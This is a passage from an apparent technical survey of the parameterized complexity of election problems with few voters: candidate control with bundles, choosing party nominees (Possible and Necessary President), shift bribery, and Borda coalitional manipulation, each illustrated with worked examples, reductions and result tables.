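For Plurality, the proof uses three voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | elements, p, sets, d |
| 2 | d, elements, p, sets |
| 3 | p, d, elements, sets |

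At first, d, p and one element each have one vote. The controller cannot take voter 2 away from d, and if she deletes p, voter 3 also moves to d. She can stop d only by making voter 1 vote for p, which requires deleting every element. In the example, deleting A and C gives p two votes and leaves d with one.

Three is the smallest possible number of voters here. If d wins an election with one or two voters, it has at least one vote. Deleting other candidates cannot take that vote away, and no rival can get more than one, so d still wins.

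Under Veto, the problem is hard even with one voter. She ranks the set candidates first, then d, then the element candidates. She vetoes d only when all the element candidates are gone, and then any remaining set candidate beats d.

### Adding bundles

Adding bundles is easier than deleting them under Plurality, Veto, t-Approval and t-Veto. The voters give out only t·n points or vetoes, so at most t·n added candidates can receive one. Deletion has no such limit, and the controller may have to delete hundreds of candidates even with one voter.

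Chen and colleagues use this to show that adding bundles is in XP for both constructive and destructive control. Their earlier algorithm guessed each voter's top or bottom t candidates. The new one also guesses which bundle each added candidate among them came from, which gives m^(2tn) guesses and a running time of O(m^(2tn)·m·n).

The first guess is unnecessary. Under t-Approval, the controller needs at most one bundle for each added candidate who receives points, because leaving out the other bundles doesn't change any voter's top t candidates. An algorithm can therefore try every set of at most t·n bundles. Under t-Veto, it may need one more bundle to add a challenger without vetoes. For Plurality with three voters and 200 candidates, trying these sets takes about a second at a billion steps a second, compared with more than a year for guessing both the votes and the bundles.

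Making p win by adding bundles is W[1]-hard under all four rules, because the problem is already W[1]-hard when candidates are added singly. Stopping d by adding bundles is still FPT under Plurality and Veto. For Plurality, Chen and colleagues replace each newcomer's signature with that of its whole bundle and then use the same table as before. In the earlier example, a had the signature 100 and b had 010. If a's bundle also contains b, its signature is 110, and adding this bundle alone puts r ahead of d.

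If the challenger is a newcomer, the algorithm first adds a bundle that contains it. It can use the same table for every candidate in that bundle, so the total time is O(m²·n·2^n), the same as without bundles.

### Approving two or more candidates

For t-Approval with t ≥ 2, Chen and colleagues prove that stopping d by adding bundles is W[1]-hard. They reduce from Multi-Coloured Clique, with one newcomer for each vertex and one for each edge. An edge's bundle contains the edge and both its endpoints. The registered candidates are d, a challenger w and some dummies. For 2-Approval and three colours, the voters are:

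| Number of voters | Ranking | Whom they approve at first |
|---|---|---|
| One for each pair of colours (3) | edges between the two colours, a dummy, d | the dummy and d |
| One for each colour (3) | vertices of that colour, w, a dummy | w and the dummy |
| Two others (2) | d, a dummy | d and the dummy |

At first d has five points and w has three, and the controller may add three bundles. The last two voters always approve d, and no dummy or newcomer ever gets more than one point, so only w can beat d. For w to beat d, d must lose all three points from the first group, which takes one edge for each pair of colours. But w must keep all its points, so no two vertices of the same colour may join the election. The three edges therefore have only three endpoints in total, and these form a clique.

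In the six-vertex network used earlier, adding the edges r1–g2, r1–b2 and g2–b2 brings in only r1, g2 and b2, and w beats d by three points to two. If the controller adds r1–g1 instead of r1–g2, both green vertices join the election. The voter for green then approves g1 and g2 instead of w, so w and d tie and d still wins.

This construction needs far fewer voters than the one for adding single candidates under Plurality. For a clique of size ten, it needs 64 voters instead of 1,020.

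Chen and colleagues' table for t-Approval without bundles fails here because the bundles overlap. The edges r1–g2 and r1–b2 both bring in r1, so adding their numbers would count r1 twice. Under Plurality, a candidate can appear twice without causing an error because merging takes the larger digit. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difference from Plurality to the fact that bundles with the same signature can have different sizes, but their table already counts newcomers, so it could handle different sizes. If the bundles are disjoint, adding the numbers is correct, and the problem is FPT for every fixed t under both t-Approval and t-Veto.

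For t-Veto with t ≥ 2 and overlapping bundles, the problem of stopping d was open in 2017. It is in XP, but Chen and colleagues found neither an FPT algorithm nor a proof of W[1]-hardness. Reversing the ballots is not enough to adapt the t-Approval proof, because a newcomer with few points is harmless under t-Approval, but one with few vetoes may beat d by itself under t-Veto. A controller could therefore succeed without finding a clique.

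### Borda, Copeland and Maximin

Under Borda, stopping d by adding candidates was easy because the new candidates' effects on the score gap between d and a challenger add up. When candidates are added in overlapping bundles, the bundles' effects no longer add up, and Chen and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard with two voters.

For the four-element example, the registered candidates are d, w and three dummies. The first voter ranks d first, then the dummies, w, the sets and the elements. The second ranks w first, then the elements, d, the sets and the dummies. Initially, d leads w by three points. Each element that joins gives w one more point than d, because the second voter ranks it between them. The sets do not affect the gap. So w overtakes d only if all four elements join, and with only two additions allowed, this again requires adding A and C.

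If the bundles are disjoint, the controller can add up the effects within each bundle and choose the best bundles in polynomial time, for any number of voters. The same is true for Copeland.

The next table gives Chen and colleagues' results for all seven rules or families of rules, with t ≥ 2 for t-Approval and t-Veto. A number means the problem is NP-hard with that many voters.

| Rule | Delete, constructive | Delete, destructive | Add, constructive | Add, destructive |
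|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 3 | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT |
| t-Approval | 1 | 2 | W[1]-hard, in XP | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| t-Veto | 1 | 1 | W[1]-hard, in XP | In XP, otherwise open |
| Borda | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copeland | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | 6 | P |

For Copeland without bundles, Schlotter and Cechlárová cite hardness proofs for constructive control that need between six and ten voters when α is 0 or 1. Bundles reduce this to three for adding and one for deleting. For adding under Maximin, bundles don't change the best number known here, since the construction with stars also used six voters.

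Maximin is also the only rule in the table with a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems. The earlier argument that two added candidates are enough to stop d from winning also works for bundles, so the controller never needs to add more than two bundles.

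## Choosing party nominees when voters are few

The candidates in a bundle join an election together, but a political party may be allowed to put forward only one of its members. In 2024 the US Democrats replaced Joe Biden with Kamala Harris as their candidate for president. Before Poland's 2020 presidential election, the largest opposition group replaced its primary winner after her support dropped. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* cites both as examples of strategic nomination, though neither substitute won.

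Such choices also come up in elections with few voters. For example, when a university's senate elects the rector, several professors from each faculty may want to stand, but the faculty will usually back only one.

### Two questions about nominees

In the model, each candidate belongs to one party, and each party must nominate exactly one of its members. As in the other control problems, everyone knows how each voter ranks all the potential nominees. Possible President is the problem of deciding whether a given party wins for at least one choice of nominees by all the parties. Necessary President is the problem of deciding whether a given nominee p wins whichever members the other parties nominate.

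Take the following Plurality election with three parties, {p}, {a, b} and {x, y}.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | p | a | b | x | y |
| v2 | a | p | x | y | b |
| v3 | x | b | p | a | y |
| v4 | b | y | a | x | p |
| v5 | y | x | a | b | p |

The other two parties can choose their nominees in four ways.

| Nominees besides p | Votes for p | Votes for a or b | Votes for x or y |
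|---|---|---|---|
| a and x | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a and y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b and x | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b and y | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In three of the four cases p wins in a tie, so the answer to Possible President is yes. In the fourth, p loses to a and x, so p is not a necessary president.

Choosing nominees amounts to deleting candidates until each party has one member left, with no limit on the number of deletions. Possible President corresponds to constructive control, and Necessary President corresponds to destructive control with the answers reversed, because p is a necessary president exactly when no choice of nominees by the other parties prevents p from winning.

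The Plurality algorithm for deleting candidates does not work for Possible President, because it stops as soon as no rival has too many votes. If all five candidates in the example could stand, each would get one vote, and p would win without any deletions. But the parties must keep deleting candidates, and every deletion can pass votes to another rival. Deleting b and y, for example, gives a and x more votes than p.

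### The question about the number of voters

Faliszewski and other colleagues introduced both problems in 2016. They proved that Possible President is NP-complete under Plurality and that Necessary President is coNP-complete, which means it is equally hard but has short certificates for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Such a certificate is a set of nominees with whom p loses.

In 2019, Misra proved that Possible President under Plurality is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of parties. The problem is in XP because an algorithm can try every set of nominees, and q parties of at most s members each give at most s^q sets. Both problems are therefore FPT when q and s are both parameters, under any rule whose winner is quick to compute.

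Misra also asked whether Possible President is FPT in the number of voters. In 2024, Schlotter, Cechlárová and a coauthor showed that it is not, unless FPT = W[1], even if the number of parties is also a parameter.

### A party for each colour

The proof starts from Multi-Coloured Clique, like the proof for adding candidates under Plurality. Each colour has a party made up of the vertices of that colour, and each pair of colours has a party made up of the edges between them. The remaining party is {p}. Each party must nominate exactly one candidate, and this rule, instead of a budget, forces the choice of one vertex of each colour and one edge for each pair of colours.

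For the six-vertex network used earlier, this gives seven parties:

- {p}
- red: {r1, r2}
- green: {g1, g2}
- blue: {b1, b2}
- red–green: {r1g1, r1g2, r2g2}
- red–blue: {r1b2}
- green–blue: {g1b1, g2b2}

The original proof requires p to win alone. With one voter fewer, it works when ties count as winning:

- Four voters rank p first.
- For each colour, four voters rank all the vertices of that colour first.
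- For each ordered pair of colours, two voters rank the vertices of the first colour and the edges between the two colours above everyone else. Each vertex comes directly after its own edges, and the two voters list the vertices in opposite orders.

The last group has four voters for red and green:

| Ordered pair | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Red, green | r1g1, r1g2, r1, r2g2, r2 |
| Red, green | r2g2, r2, r1g1, r1g2, r1 |
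| Green, red | r1g1, g1, r1g2, r2g2, g2 |
| Green, red | r1g2, r2g2, g2, r1g1, g1 |

Whichever nominees the parties choose, p gets four votes, and each vertex nominee gets four from the voters for its colour. So p wins only if no vertex nominee gets a vote from the last group, which means every voter in that group must prefer the edge nominee to the vertex nominee.

Suppose the red party nominates r1 and the red–green party nominates r1g2. Both voters for red and green vote for r1g2, because it is above r1 in both rankings. If the red party nominates r2 instead, the second voter prefers r2 to r1g2. That gives r2 a fifth vote, and p loses. p also loses whenever an edge nominee does not touch the nominated vertex, because one of the two opposite orders ranks the vertex above the edge.

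For p to win, each edge nominee must therefore connect the two nominated vertices of its colours, so the nominated vertices form a clique. Conversely, if the parties nominate r1, g2, b2 and the three edges between them, each edge gets four votes and all seven nominees tie.

With h colours, the election has 2h² + 2h + 4 voters and (h² + h)/2 + 1 parties. Both numbers depend only on h, so the problem is W[1]-hard when both are parameters. For ten colours, the election has 224 voters, far fewer than in the proof for adding candidates.

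### Guessing who gets the votes

For each fixed number n of voters, guessing still solves Possible President under Plurality in polynomial time. The algorithm guesses which candidates, at most n of them, will get votes. It discards the guess if two of these candidates belong to the same party or if p does not win among them.

Each remaining party must nominate a member who will not get any votes, so every voter must prefer some guessed candidate to this member. These parties can choose independently because their nominees do not change anyone's vote. The algorithm takes O(n·m^(n+1)) steps, and similar algorithms work for t-Approval and t-Veto.

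If the parties are also small, Possible President under Plurality becomes FPT. The algorithm guesses which voters will vote for p and which of the others will vote together. To find a nominee for each of these groups without trying every candidate, it then gives each candidate outside p's party a random label, either the number of a group or blank.

Suppose a solution exists. The labels are right if the nominee who gets each group's votes carries that group's number and everyone else in that nominee's party is blank. With five voters and two-member parties, at most three rivals can get votes if p wins alone. A random labelling is then right with probability at least 1/4^6, or 1 in 4,096, however many candidates there are.

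With the right labels, the deletions are forced again:

1. Delete every candidate whom one of p's voters prefers to p.
2. If the top remaining candidate of a voter in some group does not carry that group's number, delete that candidate. Repeat until this no longer happens.
3. If two members of the same party are now both at the top of some ballot, delete both and return to step 2.

Each remaining candidate at the top of a ballot becomes a nominee, and the other parties nominate any member they have left. If a party has nobody left, the algorithm tries other labels. A fixed list of labellings that always includes a right one can replace the random labels, so the algorithm can also work without randomness.

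Small parties help under Veto for a simpler reason. If there are at least n + 2 parties, at least two nominees get no vetoes, so p cannot win alone. Otherwise there are at most n + 1 parties, and so at most s^(n+1) sets of nominees to try.

Under t-Approval with t ≥ 2, the problem is W[1]-hard in n even if no party has more than two members. A party may have to nominate someone whom a voter prefers to p, to keep a dangerous rival out of that voter's top t. These nominees also receive points, so the parties have to coordinate their nominations.

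### Finding nominees who beat p

Necessary President is easier because the other parties only need one nominee w with more votes than p. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* shows that it is FPT in n under t-Approval and t-Veto for every fixed t. For Plurality, the algorithm works like this:

1. Guess the challenger w.
2. Guess which voters will vote for w, which will vote for p, and which of the others will vote together. Discard the guess unless w gets more votes than p and each of their voters prefers the one she is meant to vote for.
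3. For each group of other voters, find the parties that have a suitable member. Everyone in the group must prefer this member to both p and w, while p's voters must prefer p and w's voters must prefer w.
4. Assign a different suitable party to each group. Every party left over must nominate someone whom all of w's voters rank below w. If this is possible, p is not a necessary president.

In the five-voter example, the algorithm succeeds with a as the challenger. The right guess is that v2 and v4 vote for a, v1 votes for p, and v3 and v5 vote together. Only x is suitable for v3 and v5, because v3 ranks y last. With x as the nominee, a beats p by two votes to one.

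Step 4 is a matching problem, like assigning workers to jobs they can do, and has well-known fast algorithms. The number of guesses in step 2 depends only on n, so the whole algorithm is FPT.

If some set of nominees makes w beat p, the algorithm finds a matching when it correctly guesses how the voters split, because those nominees are suitable. Conversely, any matching it finds makes w beat p. The chosen nominees may take votes from each other but not from w, and p cannot gain votes from the groups because everyone in them prefers some nominee to p.

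In Possible President, it matters whether the nominees take votes from each other, because one of them could then overtake p. Each nominee therefore has to be compatible with all the others, as in a clique. In Necessary President, a group's nominee only has to be compatible with p and w, and the groups need different parties.

For t-Approval, the algorithm guesses which of the voters' top t places will go to the same party. Even for Plurality, its guaranteed running time with n voters and m candidates is on the order of m^3.5·n^(n+4.5) steps. For ten voters and 200 candidates, that is more than a million years at a billion steps a second.

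The table method from the destructive deletion problem is much faster. For each challenger w, it now goes through the other parties one at a time and adds one member of each, so it has no deletions to count. Under Plurality it again takes O(m²·n·2^n) steps, which would run in less than half a second in the same case. It also works for t-Approval and t-Veto.

### Borda, Copeland and Maximin

*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* gives polynomial-time algorithms for Necessary President under all three of these rules, for any number of voters. For Borda and Copeland, the method is close to the one for stopping d by adding or deleting candidates. The algorithm guesses w, then has each other party nominate the member who adds most to w's lead over p.

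In the five-voter example under Borda, a starts one point ahead of p, because three of the five voters prefer a. Nominating x raises this lead to two points, and nominating y leaves it at one. With x, a gets six points, x five and p four.

For Maximin, the algorithm also guesses which nominee will give p its worst result. Every remaining party then needs a member against whom w does better than this worst result.

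Possible President is much harder under these rules, as constructive control was. In the next table, a number means that the problem is NP-hard with that many voters. The last row comes from Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026), who count ties as winning, while the other rows require p to win alone.

| Rule | Few voters | Few voters and small parties | Few voters and few parties |
|---|---|---|---|
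| Plurality | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| t-Approval, t ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard, in XP | W[1]-hard, in XP | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| t-Veto | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Borda | 3 | 3 | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Copeland, α < 1 | 2 | 2 | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Copeland, α = 1 | 3 | 3 | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Maximin | 4 | 4 | FPT |
| Schulze | 3 | 3 | W[1]-hard, in XP |

The voter numbers for small parties all hold when each party has at most two members. Parameterized by the number of parties, Possible President is W[1]-hard with only six voters under Borda and four under Copeland. Schlotter and Cechlárová left open whether it is FPT in this parameter under Copeland with two or three voters.

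Under Copeland with two voters, the difficulty of the problem depends on how much a tie is worth. If both voters prefer a to b and b to c, they also both prefer a to c, so head-to-head wins cannot form a cycle. Schlotter and Cechlárová show that when a tie is worth as much as a win (α = 1), p can win alone only by beating every other nominee. Every other party therefore needs a member whom both voters rank below p, which is easy to check. When a tie is worth less than a win, a candidate can lead by having more wins than the others, and the problem is NP-complete.

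Maximin is the only rule in the table for which Possible President is FPT in the number of parties alone. A rival's Maximin score is low if just one other nominee does well enough against her. An algorithm can therefore guess p's final score and, for each rival party, which other party's nominee will keep that rival's score below p's. With q parties, there are at most q^q such patterns. Each party depends on only one other, so the nominees don't all have to be pairwise compatible, as they would in a clique. Schlotter and Cechlárová prove the result by reducing the problem to finding these sparse patterns in a directed graph.

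### Schulze voting

Cechlárová and colleagues show that under the Schulze rule, which compares the strongest paths between candidates, both problems take linear time with two voters and are hard with three or more.

With two voters, a candidate wins a head-to-head contest only if both voters prefer that candidate, so whenever a path of such wins leads from one candidate to another, the first also beats the second directly. Therefore p wins exactly when no other nominee ranks above p on both ballots. The answer to Possible President is yes if every other party has a member whom at least one voter ranks below p. The answer to Necessary President is yes if no member of another party ranks above p on both ballots.

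With more voters, paths can lead to candidates whom p does not beat directly, and the nominees determine which paths exist. For four voters, the hardness proof for Possible President starts from 3-SAT. There is a candidate for each condition in the formula, and all these candidates beat p by three votes to one. To win, p needs an equally strong path back to each of them. Such a path has three steps:

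1. from p to a value, such as "A is true";
2. from the value to one of the places where it appears in the formula;
3. from this place to the condition that contains it.

The candidates "A is true" and "A is false" belong to the same party, so the party's choice of nominee sets the value of A. The places where these values appear are also candidates in two-member parties, which can always nominate the ones that match the chosen value. So p can win exactly when some choice of values satisfies every condition.

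Necessary President is coNP-complete under the Schulze rule, again with three or more voters. The proof needs parties of up to three members when the number of voters is odd and up to two when it is even. The easy method that works for Borda and Copeland fails here because a nominee's effect on the contest between p and w depends on whom the other parties nominate. For example, she may complete a path from p to w if another party nominates a particular member, and make no difference otherwise.

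Ranked pairs, which also depends on chains of wins, has the same difficulty. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* proves that Necessary President is coNP-complete under this rule with 12 voters and two-member parties. With 20 voters, the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of parties.

### Three voters and a tree of parties

Cechlárová and colleagues also show that both Schulze problems are W[1]-hard in the number of parties for some constant numbers of voters. Possible President is W[1]-hard for every even number of voters from eight up, but it is FPT in the number of parties with three voters.

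With three voters, one candidate can beat another only by 3–0 or 2–1. If all three voters prefer some candidate c to p, no path of unanimous wins leads from p back to c, because such a path would mean that everyone prefers p to c. Nominating c would therefore make p lose, so the algorithm can delete all such candidates at the start.

After that, nobody beats p by more than 2–1, so any path from p to a rival is strong enough. Therefore, p wins exactly when there is a path from p to every other nominee. In that case, some of the head-to-head wins form a tree rooted at p, in which each nominee beats those directly below her.

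The algorithm guesses which party is in each place in this tree and works up from the bottom. Every member of a party at the bottom is acceptable. A member of any other party is acceptable if she beats at least one acceptable member of each party directly below hers. If p is acceptable, the algorithm answers yes.

There are at most q^q trees for q parties, and checking each one takes O(m²) steps. Party size affects only the time needed to check each tree. Suppose p is the only member of its party and six other parties have 100 members each. There are then 10^12 sets of nominees but only 16,807 trees, and checking all the trees takes about six seconds at a billion steps a second.

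## Changing votes instead of candidates: bribery and joint misreporting

In all the problems so far, the voters rank the candidates sincerely. In other problems, someone tries to make p win by changing the votes. These problems are also easier in some cases when there are few voters.

In shift bribery, a briber pays voters to move p up their rankings while keeping the other candidates in the same order. In *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the payment can also represent the time a campaign spends persuading voters, or the money a university spends to climb in several published rankings.

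A briber wants candidate p to win, possibly in a tie, without exceeding a budget. Each voter has a price for moving p up one place, two places and so on, and moving p further never costs less. The following example uses Borda.

| Voter | Ranking | One place | Two places | Three places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | a, b, c, p | 25 | 42 | 60 |
| v2 | b, c, a, p | 11 | 30 | 55 |
| v3 | a, c, b, p | 18 | 40 | 70 |

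At first a has seven points, b six, c five and p none. Moving p up one place gives it a point and takes one from the candidate it passes. The cheapest solution moves p to the top of v1's ballot and up one place on each of the other two, which costs 60 + 11 + 18 = 89. Then p and a tie with five points each.

### Guessing how far p moves

The algorithm can guess how many places p climbs on each ballot. Each voter has at most m options, so there are at most m^n combinations, or 64 in the example. Each combination fixes every ballot, so the algorithm only has to add up the prices and compute the winner. Shift bribery is therefore in XP for every rule whose winner is quick to compute.

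This includes Borda, even though candidate control under Borda is NP-hard with a constant number of voters. A briber who can only move p has far fewer possible ballots to consider than a controller who can delete any set of rivals. With 200 candidates, the briber has at most 200 possible ballots to consider per voter.

Under t-Approval, it only matters whether p reaches a voter's top t, so each voter has two options and there are at most 2^n combinations. Elkind and colleagues had already shown that this case is in P for any number of voters. When p enters a voter's top t, it pushes out only the candidate in place t. An algorithm can therefore guess p's final score, buy the cheapest votes that bring each stronger rival down to that score, and then buy the cheapest remaining votes that p needs to reach it.

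Two options per voter are also enough if each voter charges the same amount however far p moves (all-or-nothing prices). The briber can then move p to the top of every ballot she pays for, since this never hurts p under Borda, Copeland and Maximin. Trying all 2^n sets of voters to bribe gives an FPT algorithm.

### Why one unit per place is harder

Under unit prices, moving the preferred candidate up one place costs one unit on every ballot. Shift bribery is then W[1]-hard in n under all three rules, even though unit prices look simpler than all-or-nothing prices. Bredereck, Chen and their co-authors prove this for Copeland. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2016) prove it for Borda in *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections*, and the same technique works for Maximin. Unit prices are a special case of convex prices, where each further place costs at least as much as the one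 before, and of unrestricted prices, so the hardness carries over to both.

The Borda proof starts from a relative of Multi-Coloured Clique. Given a network whose vertices have h colours, the problem is to choose one vertex of each colour so that no two of them share an edge. The election has a candidate for each vertex and each edge. For each colour there are two important voters. If the red vertices are r1, r2 and r3, their ballots begin like this:

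| Voter | Ranking down to p |
|---|---|
| First | r1, edges of r1, r2, edges of r2, r3, edges of r3, p |
| Second | edges of r3, r3, edges of r2, r2, edges of r1, r1, p |

The other voters' ballots set the scores so that p, after spending the whole budget, is still one point behind every vertex and edge candidate it has not passed. So p has to pass every vertex and edge candidate at least once. For each colour, the budget is just enough to pass all its vertices, and the edges of all but one of them. Filler candidates make every vertex cost the same. To skip the edges of r2, for example, p moves past r3 and its edges on the first ballot, and past r1, its edges and r2 on the second.

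An edge between a red and a green vertex appears on the ballots of both colours, so p misses it completely only if p skips the edges of both endpoints. Therefore p can win exactly when the briber can skip one vertex of each colour without skipping both ends of any edge, that is, when the skipped vertices solve the original problem.

The distance p moves on these two ballots encodes which vertex of one colour is chosen. With all-or-nothing prices, the briber would move p straight to the top, so the distance could not encode a choice.

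The Borda proof uses 4h + 2 voters and the Copeland proof uses 2h + 3. For h = 10, that is 42 and 23 voters, far fewer than in the proof for adding candidates under Plurality. Both numbers grow linearly with h, so ETH, before it was refuted, implied that the exponent in m^n could be improved by at most a constant factor.

In all these results, n counts every voter, including those the briber doesn't pay. When the parameter is instead the number of bribed voters, shift bribery is W[2]-hard under Borda, Copeland and Maximin, even with all-or-nothing prices.

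*Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections* (Zhou and Guo, 2020) studies rules that eliminate candidates in rounds, again with unit prices. Making p the only winner is FPT in n under the Hare rule, which eliminates the candidates with the fewest first places. It is W[1]-hard under the Baldwin rule, which eliminates those with the lowest Borda score, and the Nanson rule, which eliminates those with below-average Borda scores. Zhou and Guo left the question open for the Coombs rule, which eliminates those with the most last places.

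### Near-optimal bribes from coarser guesses

A briber who is willing to pay slightly too much can make do with less precise guesses. Bredereck, Chen and their co-authors guess roughly how much each voter receives instead of exactly how far p moves. Suppose that the briber in the three-voter example accepts a bribe that costs up to 50% more than necessary. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess the largest amount that the cheapest solution pays to any one voter. This amount is one of the listed prices, so there are fewer than m·n possibilities. Here the right guess is 60.
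2. Take 50% of this amount and divide it by the number of voters, which gives 10. Round every price up to a multiple of 10, and cross out prices above 60.
3. Guess how much each voter receives in rounded prices: 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 60. Move p as far up her ballot as this amount allows.
4. Among the combinations that make p win, choose the one with the lowest rounded cost.

After the second step, the prices are:

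| Voter | One place | Two places | Three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| v2 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| v3 | 20 | 40 | – |

The cheapest solution now seems to cost 60 + 20 + 20 = 100. Moving p to the top of v1's ballot and up two places on v2's also makes p win, tied with a and b at five points, and seems to cost only 90, so the algorithm chooses this solution. Its true cost is also 90, one more than necessary.

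Rounding adds less than 10 per voter, so less than 30 in total. The cheapest solution costs at least 60, because it pays that much to one voter, so the chosen bribe costs at most one and a half times the minimum. The argument also assumes that moving further up never hurts p, since the third step may move p further than the cheapest solution does.

The algorithm tries every possible amount in step 1 and returns the cheapest successful bribe it finds. To stay within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, it needs to try about (n/ε + 1)^n combinations for each amount. The running time is FPT for any fixed ε, and the algorithm works with any prices.

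Rounding doesn't help with four candidates, because it replaces four possible moves per voter with seven amounts. With 200 candidates, there are still only seven amounts per voter, so the algorithm tries about 200,000 combinations in total instead of eight million. With ten voters and the same 50% margin, it tries about 3·10^16 instead of 10^23. At a billion steps a second, that still takes about 2,000 years, so the method is impractical for a committee of ten.

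*Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (2019) gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme for every rule that awards points by position, including Borda. The scheme finds a bribe within any fixed percentage of the minimum, however many people vote. For Copeland, the same paper gives strong evidence that good approximation is hard in general, so having few voters still helps there. Part of this evidence assumed ETH or a stronger hypothesis and no longer holds, because ETH has been refuted.

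### Bribery in committee elections

Bredereck, Faliszewski and their co-authors study the same questions for rules that elect a committee. The briber succeeds if p belongs to at least one winning committee. With few voters, the difficulty depends mostly on whether the rule uses approvals or Borda scores.

The simplest rules fill the seats with the highest-scoring candidates. Shift bribery is in P if the scores come from Plurality, or from voters who each approve as many candidates as there are seats. With Borda scores, shift bribery is W[1]-hard in n even for unit prices, because the one-seat case is the single-winner Borda problem, which is already W[1]-hard.

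The Chamberlin–Courant rules are designed to give every voter a good representative. Each voter's representative is the committee member she ranks highest, and the committee's score is the sum of the points voters give their representatives. Even finding a winning committee is NP-hard, but it is FPT in n. With approvals as points, shift bribery is also FPT in n for any prices, since the briber again has only two useful options per voter, but with Borda points it is W[1]-hard.

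The rounding method extends to committees as long as moving p up can never make p lose a seat. This fails for a greedy version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule with Borda points, which fills one seat at a time with the candidate who raises the committee's score the most. If p passes another candidate on some ballot, that candidate may lose an early seat to a third candidate. The new member may then represent p's supporters so well that p adds too little to get a seat later.

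For this greedy rule, Bredereck and colleagues prove in their committee paper that no FPT algorithm can guarantee a bribe within any constant factor of the minimum, unless FPT = W[1]. The proof needs voters with different weights. A voter of weight 100 counts as 100 voters when the rule computes the result, but adds only one to n. They conjecture that the result also holds without weights.

### Voters who misreport together

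In coalitional manipulation, a few dishonest voters, called manipulators, coordinate their ballots to make p win. They know how the honest voters will vote and can submit any rankings.

Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, give an example with two honest voters and four candidates. Here it is with the candidates renamed:

| Voter | Ranking |
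|---|---|
| Honest 1 | c, a, b, p |
| Honest 2 | b, c, a, p |
| Manipulator 1 | p, b, a, c |
| Manipulator 2 | p, a, c, b |

The honest voters give three points to a, four to b, five to c and none to p. Two manipulators who rank p first raise p to six. To keep the other candidates from overtaking p, they can give at most three more points to a, two to b and one to c, six points in total. The lower three places on their two ballots also add up to six points, so the manipulators must give each of these candidates exactly the maximum. The ballots in the table do this, and all four candidates tie at six.

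The manipulators would fail if the first one chose the ballot that looked best at the time. She would rank p first, followed by the rivals from weakest to strongest, a, b and c. All three rivals would then have five points. Whichever rival came second on the other manipulator's ballot would get two more points and beat p by seven to six.

With only one manipulator, ranking the rivals from weakest to strongest is always best, so the problem is in P. An algorithm for two manipulators therefore only has to guess one of their ballots, since it can add that ballot to the honest ones and compute the other. But even with p in first place, there are (m − 1)! possible ballots, which is 362,880 for ten candidates and about 4·10^372 for 200. With 200 candidates, shift bribery allowed at most 200 ballots per voter, because the rivals had to stay in the same order.

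*Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* (Yang and Guo, 2013) replaces this guess with a table. Each entry records which rivals have been placed and which positions they fill on the two ballots. The remaining choices don't depend on which rival is in which position, so about 8^m steps are enough for m candidates. This bound is lower than the one for guessing a ballot only when there are about 20 or more candidates, and at that size both methods would already take years. For 200 candidates, the bound is about 10^180 steps.

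### Three honest voters are enough for hardness

Two groups independently proved in 2011 that Borda manipulation is NP-complete with two manipulators. The proof by Davies and colleagues does not limit the number of honest voters. *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, by Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, shows that the problem is hard even with three honest voters, or five voters in total. The problem is therefore para-NP-hard even when the parameter n includes the manipulators.

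Both proofs start from an NP-complete number puzzle. Given r targets that add up to r(r + 1), we must write the numbers from 1 to r in each of two rows, in any order, so that every column adds up to its target. For the targets 5, 4 and 3, the rows 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are a solution. Subtracting 1 from each entry gives the points that the two manipulators give to a, b and c in the example. The rows stand for the manipulators' ballots and the columns for the rivals.

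The honest ballots must give each rival a score that leaves exactly the right number of points for the manipulators to add. Betzler and colleagues do this with three ballots by adding many low-scoring filler candidates. The manipulators can safely rank the fillers just below p, so they still have to solve the puzzle in the last r places. The proof works for any larger number of honest voters too.

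Three is the smallest number possible, because two manipulators can always make p win against two honest voters, as Shen, Tang and Deng (2020) show in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*. Each manipulator reverses one honest ballot and then moves p to the top, as in the example. An honest ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, and moving p up never lowers p's score or raises a rival's. So p has at least 2(m − 1) points, and each rival has at most that many.

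| Manipulators | Honest voters | Making p win under Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | In P |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | Always possible |
| 2 | 3 or more | NP-complete |

Shen and colleagues also prove that the problem is hard with two honest voters if one of them has weight two. A voter of weight two is equivalent to two voters with the same ballot, so the problem is already hard with three honest voters, two of whom cast identical ballots. They conjecture that the problem is hard for a coalition of several manipulators exactly when the coalition has less total weight than the honest voters.

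In the hard elections, the manipulators have no room to spare. Any j rivals must receive at least j(j − 1) points from two manipulators, because even the last j places on both ballots are worth that much. Manipulation is therefore impossible if some j rivals have room for fewer points. Betzler and colleagues show that a successful manipulation always exists, and is easy to find, if every group of j rivals has room for at least 1.5·j(j − 1) points. Only elections between these two limits can be hard.

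Simple methods usually work even there. Davies and colleagues generated elections with up to 128 candidates and 128 random votes, and computed the smallest successful coalition for 32,502 of them. In 99% of these, a coalition of that size was found by a quick method that assigns the largest points first, to the rivals with the most room per remaining place.
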